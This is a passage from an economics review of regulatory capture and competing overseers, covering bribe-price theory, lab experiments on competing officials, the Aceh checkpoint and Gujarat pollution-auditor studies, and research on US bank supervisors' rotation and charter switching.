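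The case for a second overseer is much weaker with these prices than in the redundancy argument. If each official independently has a 0.2 chance of being captured, requiring a second official's consent cuts the risk of capture to 0.04. If every official sells favors, requiring a second consent cuts the number sold by only a third. If the two officials agree on a joint price, they sell as many favors as one official would.

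### Extortion and undeserved leniency

Serving more firms is good if they deserve their permits. When an official tries to extort a bribe from a qualified firm, competition lets the firm apply to another official. But competition also lets an unqualified firm keep applying until it finds an official willing to sell approval.

The probabilities from the three-overseer example apply to both cases. Suppose that each of three officials has a 0.2 chance of being corrupt, that corrupt officials both extort bribes and sell leniency, and that applying again costs nothing.

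| Chance that | Consent of all | Consent of any |
|---|---|---|
| a qualified firm has to pay a bribe | 0.488 | 0.008 |
| an unqualified firm can buy approval | 0.008 | 0.488 |

Neither rule protects against both problems. A government that worries mainly about officials who hold up honest businesses should give those businesses a choice of official, while one that worries about firms buying their way past the rules should require several approvals. In bank supervision, capture usually means the second problem. Shleifer and Vishny's zero price would be harmful there, because a bank would get leniency for free. In practice the price would probably fall only to what the examiner needs to cover her own risk. In the example of the developer's loans, a single examiner could hold out for nearly $2 million, but two rivals who could each clear the bank would bid each other down to about $50,000.

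The choice between one official and several competing ones also affects whether firms comply. Burguet and colleagues describe a model by Drugov (2010) in which some officials are honest and firms decide whether to spend money on meeting the standard. Competition lets more unqualified firms eventually get a license, but it also lowers the bribes that qualified firms have to pay, which gives firms more reason to meet the standard. If extortion is rare, the second effect disappears. A single official then produces more compliance and less harm, partly because an unqualified firm has to pay her more. Burguet and colleagues also note that extortion makes good behavior more expensive while bribery makes bad behavior more expensive, so lower bribes are desirable only in the case of extortion.

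Li (2019) likewise warns that competition between agencies may affect law enforcement and permitting differently. Firms apply for permits but not for investigations, so when several agencies can investigate a firm, it can't escape one by going to another. Rivalry between the agencies may therefore produce more cases.

Rotation instead affects bribe prices by changing what officials know about firms. In a model by Choi and Thum (2003), which Burguet and colleagues also describe, firms must renew a license, and an official who stays in the post learns from the first round which firms can afford to pay. Replacing her lets more firms into the market if her successor cannot see who already has a license. If the successor can tell a renewal from a first application, rotation may let in more firms or fewer. As with the single window, letting in more firms is a benefit only if they are entitled to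 the license.

### Two views of competing bank supervisors

Lawyers call the US choice between state and national bank charters the dual banking system. Its defenders have mostly worried about overbearing regulators. A 1968 book by W. Brown described the system as "an escape valve from arbitrary or discriminatory chartering and regulatory policies". In the terms used above, these defenders treat the supervisor as a possible extorter, though it may demand needless restrictions rather than money.

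Scott (1977), in *The Dual Banking System*, turned this defense into an economic model in which regulatory agencies resemble firms competing for market share. If existing banks captured a single chartering agency, they could use it to keep out newcomers. With two agencies, a newcomer refused by one can apply to the other. Letting banks choose their regulator could therefore weaken the kind of capture that protects established banks from competitors.

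According to Butler and Macey (1988), in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System*, Scott expected competition to push the agencies to let banks enter more lines of business, but to leave rules that protect depositors roughly unchanged. An agency that tightened those rules alone might lose banks, and one that relaxed them alone would take the blame if banks then failed. He also found that agencies reacted more strongly to losing banks than to the prospect of gaining them.

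Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman, took the opposite view in his 1974 speech to the American Bankers Association, saying that the system fostered "what has sometimes been called 'competition in laxity'". The usual reply is that managers want to maximize their bank's value and so will choose sensible rules. Butler and Macey answer that this argument fails when deposit insurance premiums do not rise with a bank's risk.

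For example, suppose a loan is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $14 million, an average loss of $2 million. If the shareholders have only $4 million at stake, they gain $3 million on average, because the insurer pays the other $10 million when the loan fails. A manager who wants to raise the bank's share price would look for a supervisor who allows the loan. A state supervisor may not object much, since banks all over the country pay into the insurance fund.

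Standards can also fall without any bank changing its supervisor. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Competition among regulators and credit market integration*, study separate regulators whose banking markets are connected. An earlier version, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia 2001), assumes that each regulator cares about the stability and efficiency of its own banking system and about its own banks' profits. When one relaxes a rule, it ignores the harm to its neighbor, so both end up with lower standards than they would have chosen together. A central regulator solves this problem but has to apply the same standard everywhere, so it is most attractive when the countries are similar and their markets are closely linked.

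In theory, regulatory competition can raise standards as well as lower them. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, start from the fact that several countries have set capital requirements above the international Basel III rules. In their model, tighter requirements change which banks stay in the market and reduce the total supply of credit, which also harms neighboring countries. Regulators acting separately then set higher requirements than they would have agreed on jointly. Lax requirements can harm neighbors too, and the result depends on which harm is larger.

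### Whether supervisors really compete

Butler and Macey reject the premise, shared by Scott and Burns, that US bank regulators compete at all. They point out that Congress did not plan the dual system of state and national banks. It created national charters in 1863 to supply a stable currency and buyers for Civil War bonds, and expected state banks to convert. When few did, Congress taxed their banknotes, but the state banks survived by offering checking accounts.

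Butler and Macey see bank regulators as a cartel that keeps new banks out, because banks have little choice between them. A new charter often takes a year or more to obtain, and a bank that switches still has to satisfy the regulator it wants to join. Federal law overrides much state law, and banks can hardly do without federal deposit insurance, which gives the federal government further power over state banks. Cartels last when they have few members, when cheating is easy to detect and when somebody can punish it. In banking, each state has only two suppliers of charters, their rules are public, and Congress can impose uniform rules on a state that defects. The one well-known defector was James Saxon, who granted national charters relatively freely as Comptroller of the Currency from 1961 to 1966. Butler and Macey concede that states sometimes pushed federal regulators to relax their rules,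 as with interest-bearing checking accounts.

Part of Butler and Macey's argument is out of date, because Congress legislated in the 1990s for two changes they wanted: insurance premiums that reflect risk and freedom for banks to open branches across state lines. Their cartel argument applies better to written rules than to examinations. A state's lending limits are public, but CAMELS ratings are confidential and rest partly on judgment, so supervisors could keep their rules similar and still compete by rating banks generously.

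On their account, a large state bank that took a national charter might also lose influence over its regulator, because it would be only mid-sized among national banks. A bank that has captured its supervisor has little reason to leave, so a low rate of switching could mean that supervisors are firm, that switching is difficult or that banks have already captured their supervisors.

If regulators do compete by being lax, one remedy is to stop institutions from choosing their regulator. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that Congress concentrated on improving coordination and overlooked the option of creating more overlap, so that no institution could choose to answer only to the weakest regulator. Institutions would then come closer to needing every regulator's consent instead of any one regulator's, which would bring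 back the risk of overcautious vetoes.

### What each theory predicts

The escape-valve view and competition in laxity both imply that some banks will leave strict supervisors and receive better ratings afterwards. If the escape-valve view is right and the old supervisor was overbearing, those banks should later fail no more often than similar banks that stayed, whereas competition in laxity implies that they should fail more often because the new supervisor is lax.

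| Theory | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Capture falls steeply with each added overseer whose consent is needed, but hardly at all if they share a superior |
| Free riding | Each overseer checks less when another covers the same firm, especially if they share the credit |
| Bribe prices | Rival officials charge less and approve more, including more applications that they should refuse |
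| Escape valve | Banks that switch get better ratings and do not fail more often later |
| Competition in laxity | Banks that switch get better ratings and fail more often later; supervisors soften when they fear losing banks |
| Regulators' cartel | Few banks switch, and both kinds of supervisor treat them much alike |
| Spillovers between countries | Standards change when a central body takes over, rising if Dell'Ariccia and Marquez are right and falling if Haufler and Maier are |

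## Experiments with competing officials and independently assigned auditors

The theory about bribe prices is the easiest of these to test in a laboratory, where researchers can set the number of officials and record every bribe. In *Corruption and competition among bureaucrats*, Ryvkin and Serra (2020) had some participants play citizens who needed a license and others play the officials who issued it. An official could demand a bribe on top of the license fee. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Industrial Organization of Corruption* (2016), each citizen at first had to deal with one assigned official. Later, citizens could get the license from any office, but had to pay to search.

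Officials demanded significantly smaller bribes when citizens could choose between officials. This was true whether the two sides were likely to meet only once, as with a driver's license, or dealt with each other repeatedly, as with the yearly renewal of a building permit. Competition had less effect when officials could talk to each other before setting their bribes, but they could not sustain collusion in the long run.

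Adding even more officials can have the opposite effect. For *Does competition among public officials reduce corruption?* (2014), Ryvkin and Serra recruited 136 students at Florida State University, 52 to play officials and 84 to play citizens. Each session had seven citizens and either three or seven offices. A license was worth 70 units to a citizen and cost 20 in official fees, so the maximum bribe of 50 would take the whole gain. Visiting another office cost 5 or 10 units. The averages below come from the last five of ten rounds, when participants had some experience with the game.

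| Offices | Cost of visiting another office | Average bribe demanded | Average bribe paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| 7 | 10 | 15.4 | 15.1 |

Bribes stayed well above the zero that Shleifer and Vishny predicted. Cheaper visits lowered bribes in every comparison. Bribes were higher with seven offices than with three when visits were cheap, but the number of offices made no clear difference when visits were expensive.

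The prediction of zero assumes that citizens can compare officials at no cost. In the experiment they seldom compared, making fewer than 0.4 extra visits per round on average. An extra visit reduced a citizen's bribe by only about 1 unit, less than the visit cost. Officials lowered their demands after rounds with more searching, but this also benefited citizens who had not searched. An official with six rivals is also unlikely to be the cheapest, so she may do better to demand a high bribe from citizens who don't look further. Ryvkin and Serra repeated the low-cost version with 68 other participants, calling the offices "stores", and found that the number of sellers no longer mattered. The published version, *Is More Competition Always Better?* (2019), attributes the difference to how people searched in the two settings.

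The two experiments' results are compatible, because one compared a single official with several and the other compared three with seven. Adding a second official seems to matter more than adding later ones.

In *A market for integrity*, Soraperra, Köbis and colleagues also used competition to reduce bribery, this time among teachers who could extract bribes from students. Raising the teachers' salaries had little or no effect, but paying them a piece rate reduced bribery substantially because it created a market that shifted power from teachers to students.

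### Lawful and unlawful favors

The citizens in Ryvkin and Serra's experiments were entitled to their licenses, so a lower bribe was a clear improvement. It would not be if a bank were buying leniency. Other remedies for extortion have the same problem. Ryvkin, Serra and Tremewan (2017), in *I paid a bribe*, studied what happens when citizens share information about bribes. The information that can lead an honest applicant to an honest official could equally lead a polluter to the most lenient one.

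A large firm would also find it easier to shop around than the students did. The cost of visiting another office kept bribes up in the laboratory, but it is trivial for a bank with a legal department. Such a firm is closer to the buyer in Shleifer and Vishny's theory, who can switch officials freely, so competition between officials who sell leniency could lower the price further than it did in the experiment.

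Ryvkin and Serra paid participants for one round, at $1 for 20 units, so the largest possible bribe was worth only $2.50. Officials also faced no risk of punishment. Ryvkin and Serra defend the method by citing a similar bribery game, in which the level of corruption in students' home countries predicted how they played, and a study in Burkina Faso, which found almost the same willingness to take bribes in the laboratory as among people who did not know they were in an experiment. This evidence supports using the laboratory to compare arrangements, but not to estimate how large bribes would be elsewhere.

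Field studies of competing officials are rare. Ryvkin and Serra mention one by Kiselev (2012), who used the density of government employees in Russian regions as a measure of competition. Firms in regions with more officials reported paying larger but less frequent bribes, though these results depend on what firms were willing to disclose.

### Truckers' bribes in Aceh

Olken and Barron avoided that problem in *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009) by sending surveyors to ride with truck drivers. On 304 trips to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh, the surveyors observed more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. The payments averaged about $40 per trip, or 13 percent of its cost. Drivers interviewed around the same time reported paying more than twice as much as the surveyors observed.

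A truck driver needs the consent of officials at every checkpoint on the route. In theory, when some checkpoints are removed, the officials at each remaining checkpoint charge more, but the driver pays less in total. A peace agreement made it possible to test this. Between September 2005 and January 2006, the government withdrew more than 31,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, many of whom had run checkpoints. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 30 to between two and three. On the part of the road in North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody, the number stayed at about 12.

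For each 1 percent fall in the number of checkpoints a driver could expect on the whole route, officers at the remaining checkpoints in North Sumatra raised the average bribe by 0.5 to 0.8 percent. Olken and Barron calculate that an 80 percent cut in checkpoints, from 90 to 18, therefore reduced total payments at checkpoints by only 51 percent. The starting figure of 90 comes from interviews with drivers, who often misremember, but the estimated rise in bribes does not depend on it.

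Officers apparently set bribes partly by bargaining on the spot. Showing a gun raised the average payment by about 17 percent. Bribes on the Meulaboh road also rose by about 16 percent from the start of a trip to the end, probably because a driver close to the destination has more to lose by turning back. Olken and Barron found no clear pattern on the other road, from Banda Aceh to Medan.

The peace agreement was not a random experiment, and the trucks belonged to firms that had agreed to take part. Olken and Barron used the Banda Aceh road, where fewer checkpoints closed during the study, to check that prices were not rising for some other reason. Their results support the theory that each added veto raises the total bribe. However, most of these payments were extortion for passage rather than bribes for leniency, since officers mentioned a violation in less than 0.5 percent of the checkpoint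 transactions.

The weigh stations are a better parallel to capture. Of the trucks in the study, 84 percent were more than 5 percent over the legal weight, and attendants were supposed to ticket them and make them unload. They ticketed only 3 percent of these trucks and took bribes from the rest. Each road had two weigh stations, so an honest attendant at either one could have stopped an overweight truck. The second station offered little protection because attendants at both took bribes to let overweight trucks through, and drivers paid them less than $9 per trip in total, on average.

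At one weigh station, Gebang, drivers could arrange the bribe in advance. They bought a dated coupon from a criminal organization for about $16 and then paid the attendants a flat $5.50, however heavy the truck was. Engineers estimate that a truck's damage to the road rises with the fourth power of its weight, so the flat price removed any reason to limit the load on the heaviest trucks, which do the most damage. A large firm could likewise pay a go-between for continuing leniency instead of bargaining over each finding.

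### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike truck drivers in Aceh, who couldn't choose their checkpoints, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could choose who audited their pollution. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. This was consent of any, because a plant needed a favorable report from only one of many competing auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this system for some of the plants. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. Who should hire the auditor is also a question for outside audits of AI developers.

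The old rules allowed the regulator to decertify dishonest auditors and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant also chose the next auditor, so this limit was not rotation in the sense used here. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping required measurements.

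The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits backchecks.
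- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of the other 240 plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. The table shows results for all pollutants combined and for suspended particles, a form of air pollution.

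| Share of readings | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: auditor falsely reported compliance | 29% | about 5% |
| Particles: auditor reported a level just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particles: backcheck found a level just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Where plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported only 7 percent of particle readings as over the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which suggests that auditors invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

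Some audit firms worked in both groups, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The change in air pollution and the increase of about 3 percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limit were both too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or had utilities cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases where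 a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the package contributed, because they had too few plants to test the parts separately. Reported pollution rose sharply in the treatment group when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. However, every treated plant's auditor became eligible for it at the same time. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. Auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked them, and checks would do little if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them.

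The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of taking away the plant's choice of auditor from the effect of adding a second overseer. It also did not test a rule requiring every overseer's consent. The backcheckers judged the auditors, so they acted more like a layer above the auditor than a second auditor whose approval the plant needed, and the first year's summary did not give the regulator enough detail to punish particular plants.

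Applying the results to a large firm requires more caution. The plants each had less than about $2 million in capital, and the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees per audit, or about $350. A small textile plant may not find it worthwhile to offer a bribe large enough to offset both that difference and the auditor's risk of losing certification. By the rule in the formal models, if hiding the developer's loans saves the bank $2 million and half the value of a bribe reaches the examiner, the reward needed to prevent collusion would be $1 million. A central pool also doesn't stop a firm from offering an auditor a job later.

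Pollution is easier to check than much of what bank examiners judge. A second team can take another water sample at the same outlet ten days later, and a large difference is good evidence that somebody misreported. Two honest examiners can read the same loan file and disagree about the borrower, so a disagreement found by a second review would be weaker evidence of capture.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the package's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial, announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment and checks on auditors' work. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial, adds that auditors now receive a predetermined fee. Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains could shrink if backcheckers began to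 collude with the auditors, and a permanent system gives everyone involved more time to get to know each other than the two-year trial did.

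## Studies of US banks under alternating and chosen supervisors

State and federal supervisors take turns examining thousands of US state banks, and the banks don't choose whose turn it is. Other banks change supervisors by switching between state and national charters. Economists with access to the confidential CAMELS ratings have studied both groups, so there is separate evidence on rotation and on choice. But nobody has assigned examiners to banks at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors and factories.

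### Taking turns on a fixed schedule

State banks might get better ratings than national banks because state supervisors are lenient, or because sounder banks prefer state charters. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by comparing each bank only with itself. They relied on a schedule that grew out of the Riegle Act of 1994. To spare state banks two examinations in the same year, Congress had the agencies set terms on which a federal supervisor could accept a state examination in place of its own. Under the resulting agreements, state and federal supervisors take turns examining most sound state banks. Examinations are 12 months apart, or 18 months for smaller banks.

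A troubled bank cannot arrange for the state examiner to come first, and federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive in a bad year. A lasting difference between state and federal ratings across many banks and examinations must therefore come from the supervisors or from how banks prepare for them.

The study covers 6,626 banks and about 45,000 examinations from 1996 to 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination take part in the rotation, so the sample leaves out banks that supervisors already considered weak. The schedule sometimes slipped, for instance when an examiner was still busy at another bank. Agarwal and colleagues dropped the roughly 10 percent of banks that never alternated, but found that including them did not change the results.

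Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did. Ratings are whole numbers, so this gap is equivalent to about one federal examination in ten ending a full point worse. The gap was almost identical for the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. It was largest for the management score (0.119 points), which leaves examiners the most discretion, and smallest for liquidity (0.057).

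The table shows which supervisor was responsible when a rating changed.

| Banks | Downgrades: federal, state | Federal share | Upgrades: federal, state | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 476, 179 | 73% | 111, 206 | 35% |
| Nonmembers, which the FDIC examines | 3,189, 2,102 | 60% | 1,221, 1,413 | 46% |
| All | 3,665, 2,281 | 62% | 1,332, 1,619 | 45% |

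Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The ratio calculated from the downgrade counts is 1.6 overall. It is 2.7 for the Federal Reserve but only 1.5 for the FDIC, which examines most of these banks. Federal examiners made 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which usually lead to supervisory action.

State examiners upgraded banks more often, so the average rating worsened in federal turns and partly recovered in state turns. Agarwal and colleagues say that state regulators counteract the federal downgrades. This may not be deliberate, since two examiners with different standards will move a rating back and forth even if neither reacts to the other. The reversals are also less important than they might appear, because banks rated 3 leave the rotation. Every upgrade in the sample is therefore from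 2 to 1, a step that Rezende notes has little effect on a bank's costs.

Banks also reported different figures to different supervisors. Loans that were at least 90 days overdue or on which the bank had stopped counting interest averaged 1.16 percent of all loans. The share was about 0.04 percentage points higher under the federal supervisor, mainly because of real estate loans. Banks also reported slightly more capital and lower profits then, and some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If banks prepare for the stricter examiner, the supervisors' standards differ by more than their ratings do. Lending grew at about the same rate under both supervisors.

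Rotation would therefore help to some extent in the invented case of the developer's loans, because a federal examiner would be somewhat more likely to report loans that a state examiner had overlooked. But the average difference between federal and state examiners is small.

### Whether the harsher rating was right

CSBS, the national association of state bank supervisors, sent the researchers a long list of objections after they published an earlier draft (CSBS 2012). It had no access to the ratings and could not check the calculations, so it disputed the assumptions behind them. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since CSBS represents state supervisors and two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks at the time.

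CSBS says that state and federal examiners share their findings, often take part in each other's examinations and discuss a downgrade before it happens. In a joint examination they settle the rating together, and the "lead agency" only manages the process. This is a fair description of how supervision works, but so much consultation should make the ratings more alike. A gap that persists anyway suggests that the supervisors' own views differ by more than their ratings do. Agarwal and colleagues also got the same results when they left out the larger nonmember banks, which state and federal examiners usually examine together.

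Another objection is that risks build up over time. A weak lending policy may cause no losses until the next examination or later, when a different supervisor has to lower the rating. This happens, but federal examiners leave such problems to state examiners as often as state examiners leave them to federal ones, so it cannot explain why one group of examiners downgrades more.

CSBS makes a stronger point when it argues that a harsher rating is not necessarily correct. Examiners have to use judgment, and a state examiner may know things about the local economy that a federal examiner does not. The gap in ratings shows only that the two disagree, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what later happened to the banks to find out who was right.

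The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed and where more came close to failing. A state whose failure rate was one standard deviation higher had a gap about 40 percent larger. The gap was also larger where banks had repaid less of their aid from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the federal rescue of 2008, and where the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets at bigger discounts. When the researchers analyzed all four measures together, only the share of banks close to failing and the discount on assets still had a clear relationship with the gap. A local property crash could also explain the pattern, since it would cause bank failures and make state supervisors reluctant to add to the damage.

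Agarwal and colleagues then found that individual banks were more likely to become "problem banks" if federal examiners had rated them more harshly than state examiners in the past. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap raised the likelihood by 40 percent. This suggests that lenient ratings delayed action that could have saved some banks. But a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, and federal examiners give many of those ratings. If they are consistently hard on a particular bank, it will have both a large gap and a higher chance of being classed as a problem bank. The study reduced this bias by accounting for the bank's earlier ratings. Actual failures would have been better evidence, but there were too few for this test.

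CSBS also asked why nobody had studied federal leniency towards the largest banks. It says that federal supervisors took no formal enforcement action against the largest banks that needed taxpayers' help in the financial crisis, and never classed any of them as a problem. According to FDIC minutes it quotes, Citigroup's liquidity rating was still 3 in November 2008, when the OCC was close to having to shut the group's national banks for lack of cash. John Dugan, the head of the OCC, said the rating reflected the rescue that the FDIC's board was about to approve. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, replied that her agency did not rate other banks that way.

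The sample includes no banks of that size, and its average nonmember bank had assets of $95 million in 1996. The evidence that federal examiners are stricter therefore comes from small and medium-sized banks. A federal supervisor may be as reluctant to act against a bank that could bring down the financial system as a state supervisor is to act against a large local employer.

### Two supervisors at once, or one at a time

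Before rotation, a state bank usually had to satisfy both supervisors in the same year, which is close to requiring every supervisor's consent. The change to rotation is therefore a rare chance to compare two ways of using the same pair of supervisors.

Agarwal and colleagues followed state banks for two years before and two years after their first alternation. They matched each one with a similar national bank or thrift (a savings institution that specializes in real estate loans), because supervision of those institutions had not changed in the same way. State banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points relative to their matches once the supervisors began to take turns, and the share of loans they reported as seriously overdue fell by 0.15 percentage points. It is more likely that examiners were finding fewer problems than that the banks had become sounder, since banks do not normally become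 sounder because examiners visit less often.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that federal standards prevailed when both supervisors examined a bank. If so, average ratings should have improved by about half the gap between federal and state ratings, or roughly 0.05 points, when states took over every second examination. The actual improvement was larger. Perhaps two supervisors working at the same time had been stricter than a federal one alone, as the redundancy argument implies. Federal examiners may also have become more lenient once they shared responsibility, or the matched banks may have differed from state banks in ways the researchers could not observe.

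Rotation saved money, and state banks' expenses fell. Rotation could also be a sensible division of labor, in which a quick state check alternates with a more thorough federal examination. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because the gap between state and federal ratings widens when the local economy is weak, which is when a thorough examination is most useful.

Whether rotation makes supervision stricter depends on the arrangement it replaces. A bank previously supervised only by its state would probably get tougher ratings if a federal examiner took over every second examination. US state banks had already been supervised by both state and federal regulators, and rotation led to more lenient treatment for them.

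### Banks that change charter

Banks seem to notice where supervisors are lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that states with a larger gap between federal and state ratings attracted more new and relocating state banks. An existing bank can also switch charters, as Colonial Bank did in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it.

Rezende studied switches between national and state charters from 1993 to 2012 among banks with assets of $20 million to $500 million. Among national banks rated 3, supervisors upgraded about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter and about a third of those that didn't switch. Among state banks rated 3, they upgraded half of those that switched to a national charter and about a third of those that didn't.

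These proportions rest on few banks, because the study includes only 288 examinations after a switch to a state charter and 98 after a switch to a national one, and most banks that switch are already rated 1 or 2. Top-rated banks had the opposite experience, as a state bank rated 1 was only half as likely to keep that rating if it took a national charter as if it stayed. Ratings therefore tended to move towards 2, the most common score, from both directions. A new supervisor who wanted to please incoming banks would have no reason to downgrade the top-rated ones, but one who did not yet know the banks well might choose 2 as a safe score.

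Selection could also explain the upgrades. Supervisors are supposed to turn away unsafe applicants, so the banks that succeed in switching may already have been recovering. After allowing for each bank's size, finances and previous rating, Rezende estimates that switching to a state charter lowers the chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12 percent to 5 percent, and that switching to a national charter lowers it from 13 percent to 4 percent. These estimates cannot account for information that supervisors have but that is missing from the data.

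### Fees as a natural experiment

Rezende therefore looked for an instrument, something that affects whether a bank switches but has no other connection with its rating. Supervisory fees are a promising candidate. They depend mainly on a bank's assets but do not always rise smoothly with them.

In New York in 2012, for example, a state bank with slightly less than $50 million in assets paid about $13,000 a year in supervisory fees, while one with slightly more paid nearly $37,000. The OCC would have charged either bank about $31,000. The smaller bank saved about $18,000 a year by having a state charter, and the larger one could have saved about $6,000 by switching to a national charter. Banks just above and just below $50 million are otherwise almost the same. If the larger ones switch more often and then receive better ratings, the switch is probably the reason.

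Actual fees also depend on ratings, since the OCC charges poorly rated banks more. Rezende removed this link by calculating what each bank would have paid based on assets alone, and by controlling for the general effect of size. The remaining variation in fees, used to explain why banks switch, comes only from jumps and bends in the fee schedules and from differences between states and years.

This method gives a much larger estimate of the effect. The chance of a rating of 3 or worse falls from 12 or 14 percent to almost zero, whichever way the bank switches. Rezende also finds that the unobserved qualities that lead banks to switch are associated with worse ratings. This would mean that supervisors were not simply admitting the best applicants.

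There are several reasons to doubt these larger estimates. Fees have only a small effect on switching. When the OCC's fees rise by a typical amount relative to a state's, the share of national banks that leave each year goes from 1.59 to 2.22 percent. Banks also respond only to their current supervisor's fees, although a bank that wanted to save money would compare both supervisors' fees. Rezende did not have the states' past fee schedules and used those of 2013 for all 20 years, which could partly explain this result.

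A more serious problem is that when Rezende uses the OCC's fees alone to explain why state banks take national charters, the fees do not predict switching at all, so they cannot show how switching affects ratings. Yet the estimated effect is the same 14 percentage points as with the other instruments. The estimate must therefore come mostly from the statistical model's assumption that the unobserved influences on switching and on ratings follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which is enough to produce an estimate without any instrument. Rezende acknowledges that this assumption accounts for most of the difference between the larger and the smaller estimates, although the fees make the results more precise.

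The instrument might also fail because fees pay for examiners, so a state with low fees could both attract banks and examine them less thoroughly. This is less of a worry because Agarwal and colleagues found no relationship between a state's leniency and its supervisory budget per dollar of bank assets.

The smaller estimates, a fall of 7 to 9 percentage points, are more reliable. They show that banks get better ratings after switching, but do not prove that switching is the cause.

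If switching does improve ratings, it does so whether banks move from the OCC to a state supervisor or the other way. Softer state supervision alone would be a poor explanation, because it would help only the banks that moved to a state charter. When Agarwal and colleagues extended their comparison to all banks, they found no clear difference between OCC and state ratings, though that estimate is very imprecise. The advantage seems to come from being new to a supervisor, who may be competing for banks or may know too little about them.

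### What happened to the banks that switched

If banks that switch get better ratings because regulators compete by being lenient, those banks should later fail more often. Rezende followed banks through the financial crisis to 2012. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched charters between 2003 and 2006 failed about three times as often as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, switchers failed about 50 percent more often.

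Data on bank failures from 1998 to 2012 support a similar conclusion. Among banks with the same ratings and similar finances, those that had switched supervisors in the previous four years were 2.7 times as likely to fail in a given year (0.74 percent compared with 0.27 percent). Rezende infers that supervisors give better ratings to banks that switch than to equally safe banks that stay.

This comparison holds the new rating constant, so it tests whether the rating was too generous. Comparing banks with similar finances, regardless of rating, is a better test of whether switchers were riskier overall. In that comparison, switchers were 2.2 times as likely to fail, but the margin of error is wide enough that they might have been no riskier. Rezende also warns that ratings are not designed to predict failure and that switching may not cause it. For instance, a plan to grow quickly might lead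 a bank both to change its charter and to take more risks.

Earlier research was more favorable to switching. Rosen's *Switching primary federal regulators* (2005) extended Rosen's 2003 paper on whether competition among bank regulators is useful or destructive. The 2005 study covers 1977 to 2003, when more than 10 percent of US banks changed their main federal regulator at least once. Rosen excluded recently merged banks because a merger can force a bank to choose a new regulator and also disturbs its accounts.

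Rosen reasoned that switching supervisors is beneficial if banks earn more without becoming more likely to fail, and harmful if they add risk without earning more. In the five years after a switch, banks' profits as a share of assets rose by about 10 percent relative to those of similar banks. Most of the gain came from switches after 1991. The banks that switched also held about 5 percent less equity as a share of assets, which left them less able to absorb losses, but their profits did not fluctuate more relative to their size. Rosen concluded that the evidence favors beneficial competition over a race to the bottom.

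One of Rosen's explanations is close to the escape-valve view. Examiners get the blame when a bank fails and little credit when a new product succeeds. Some may also want banks to stick to assets that are easy to check because it makes their own work easier. A bank with good plans and an overcautious examiner would then gain from switching regulators, and its customers might too.

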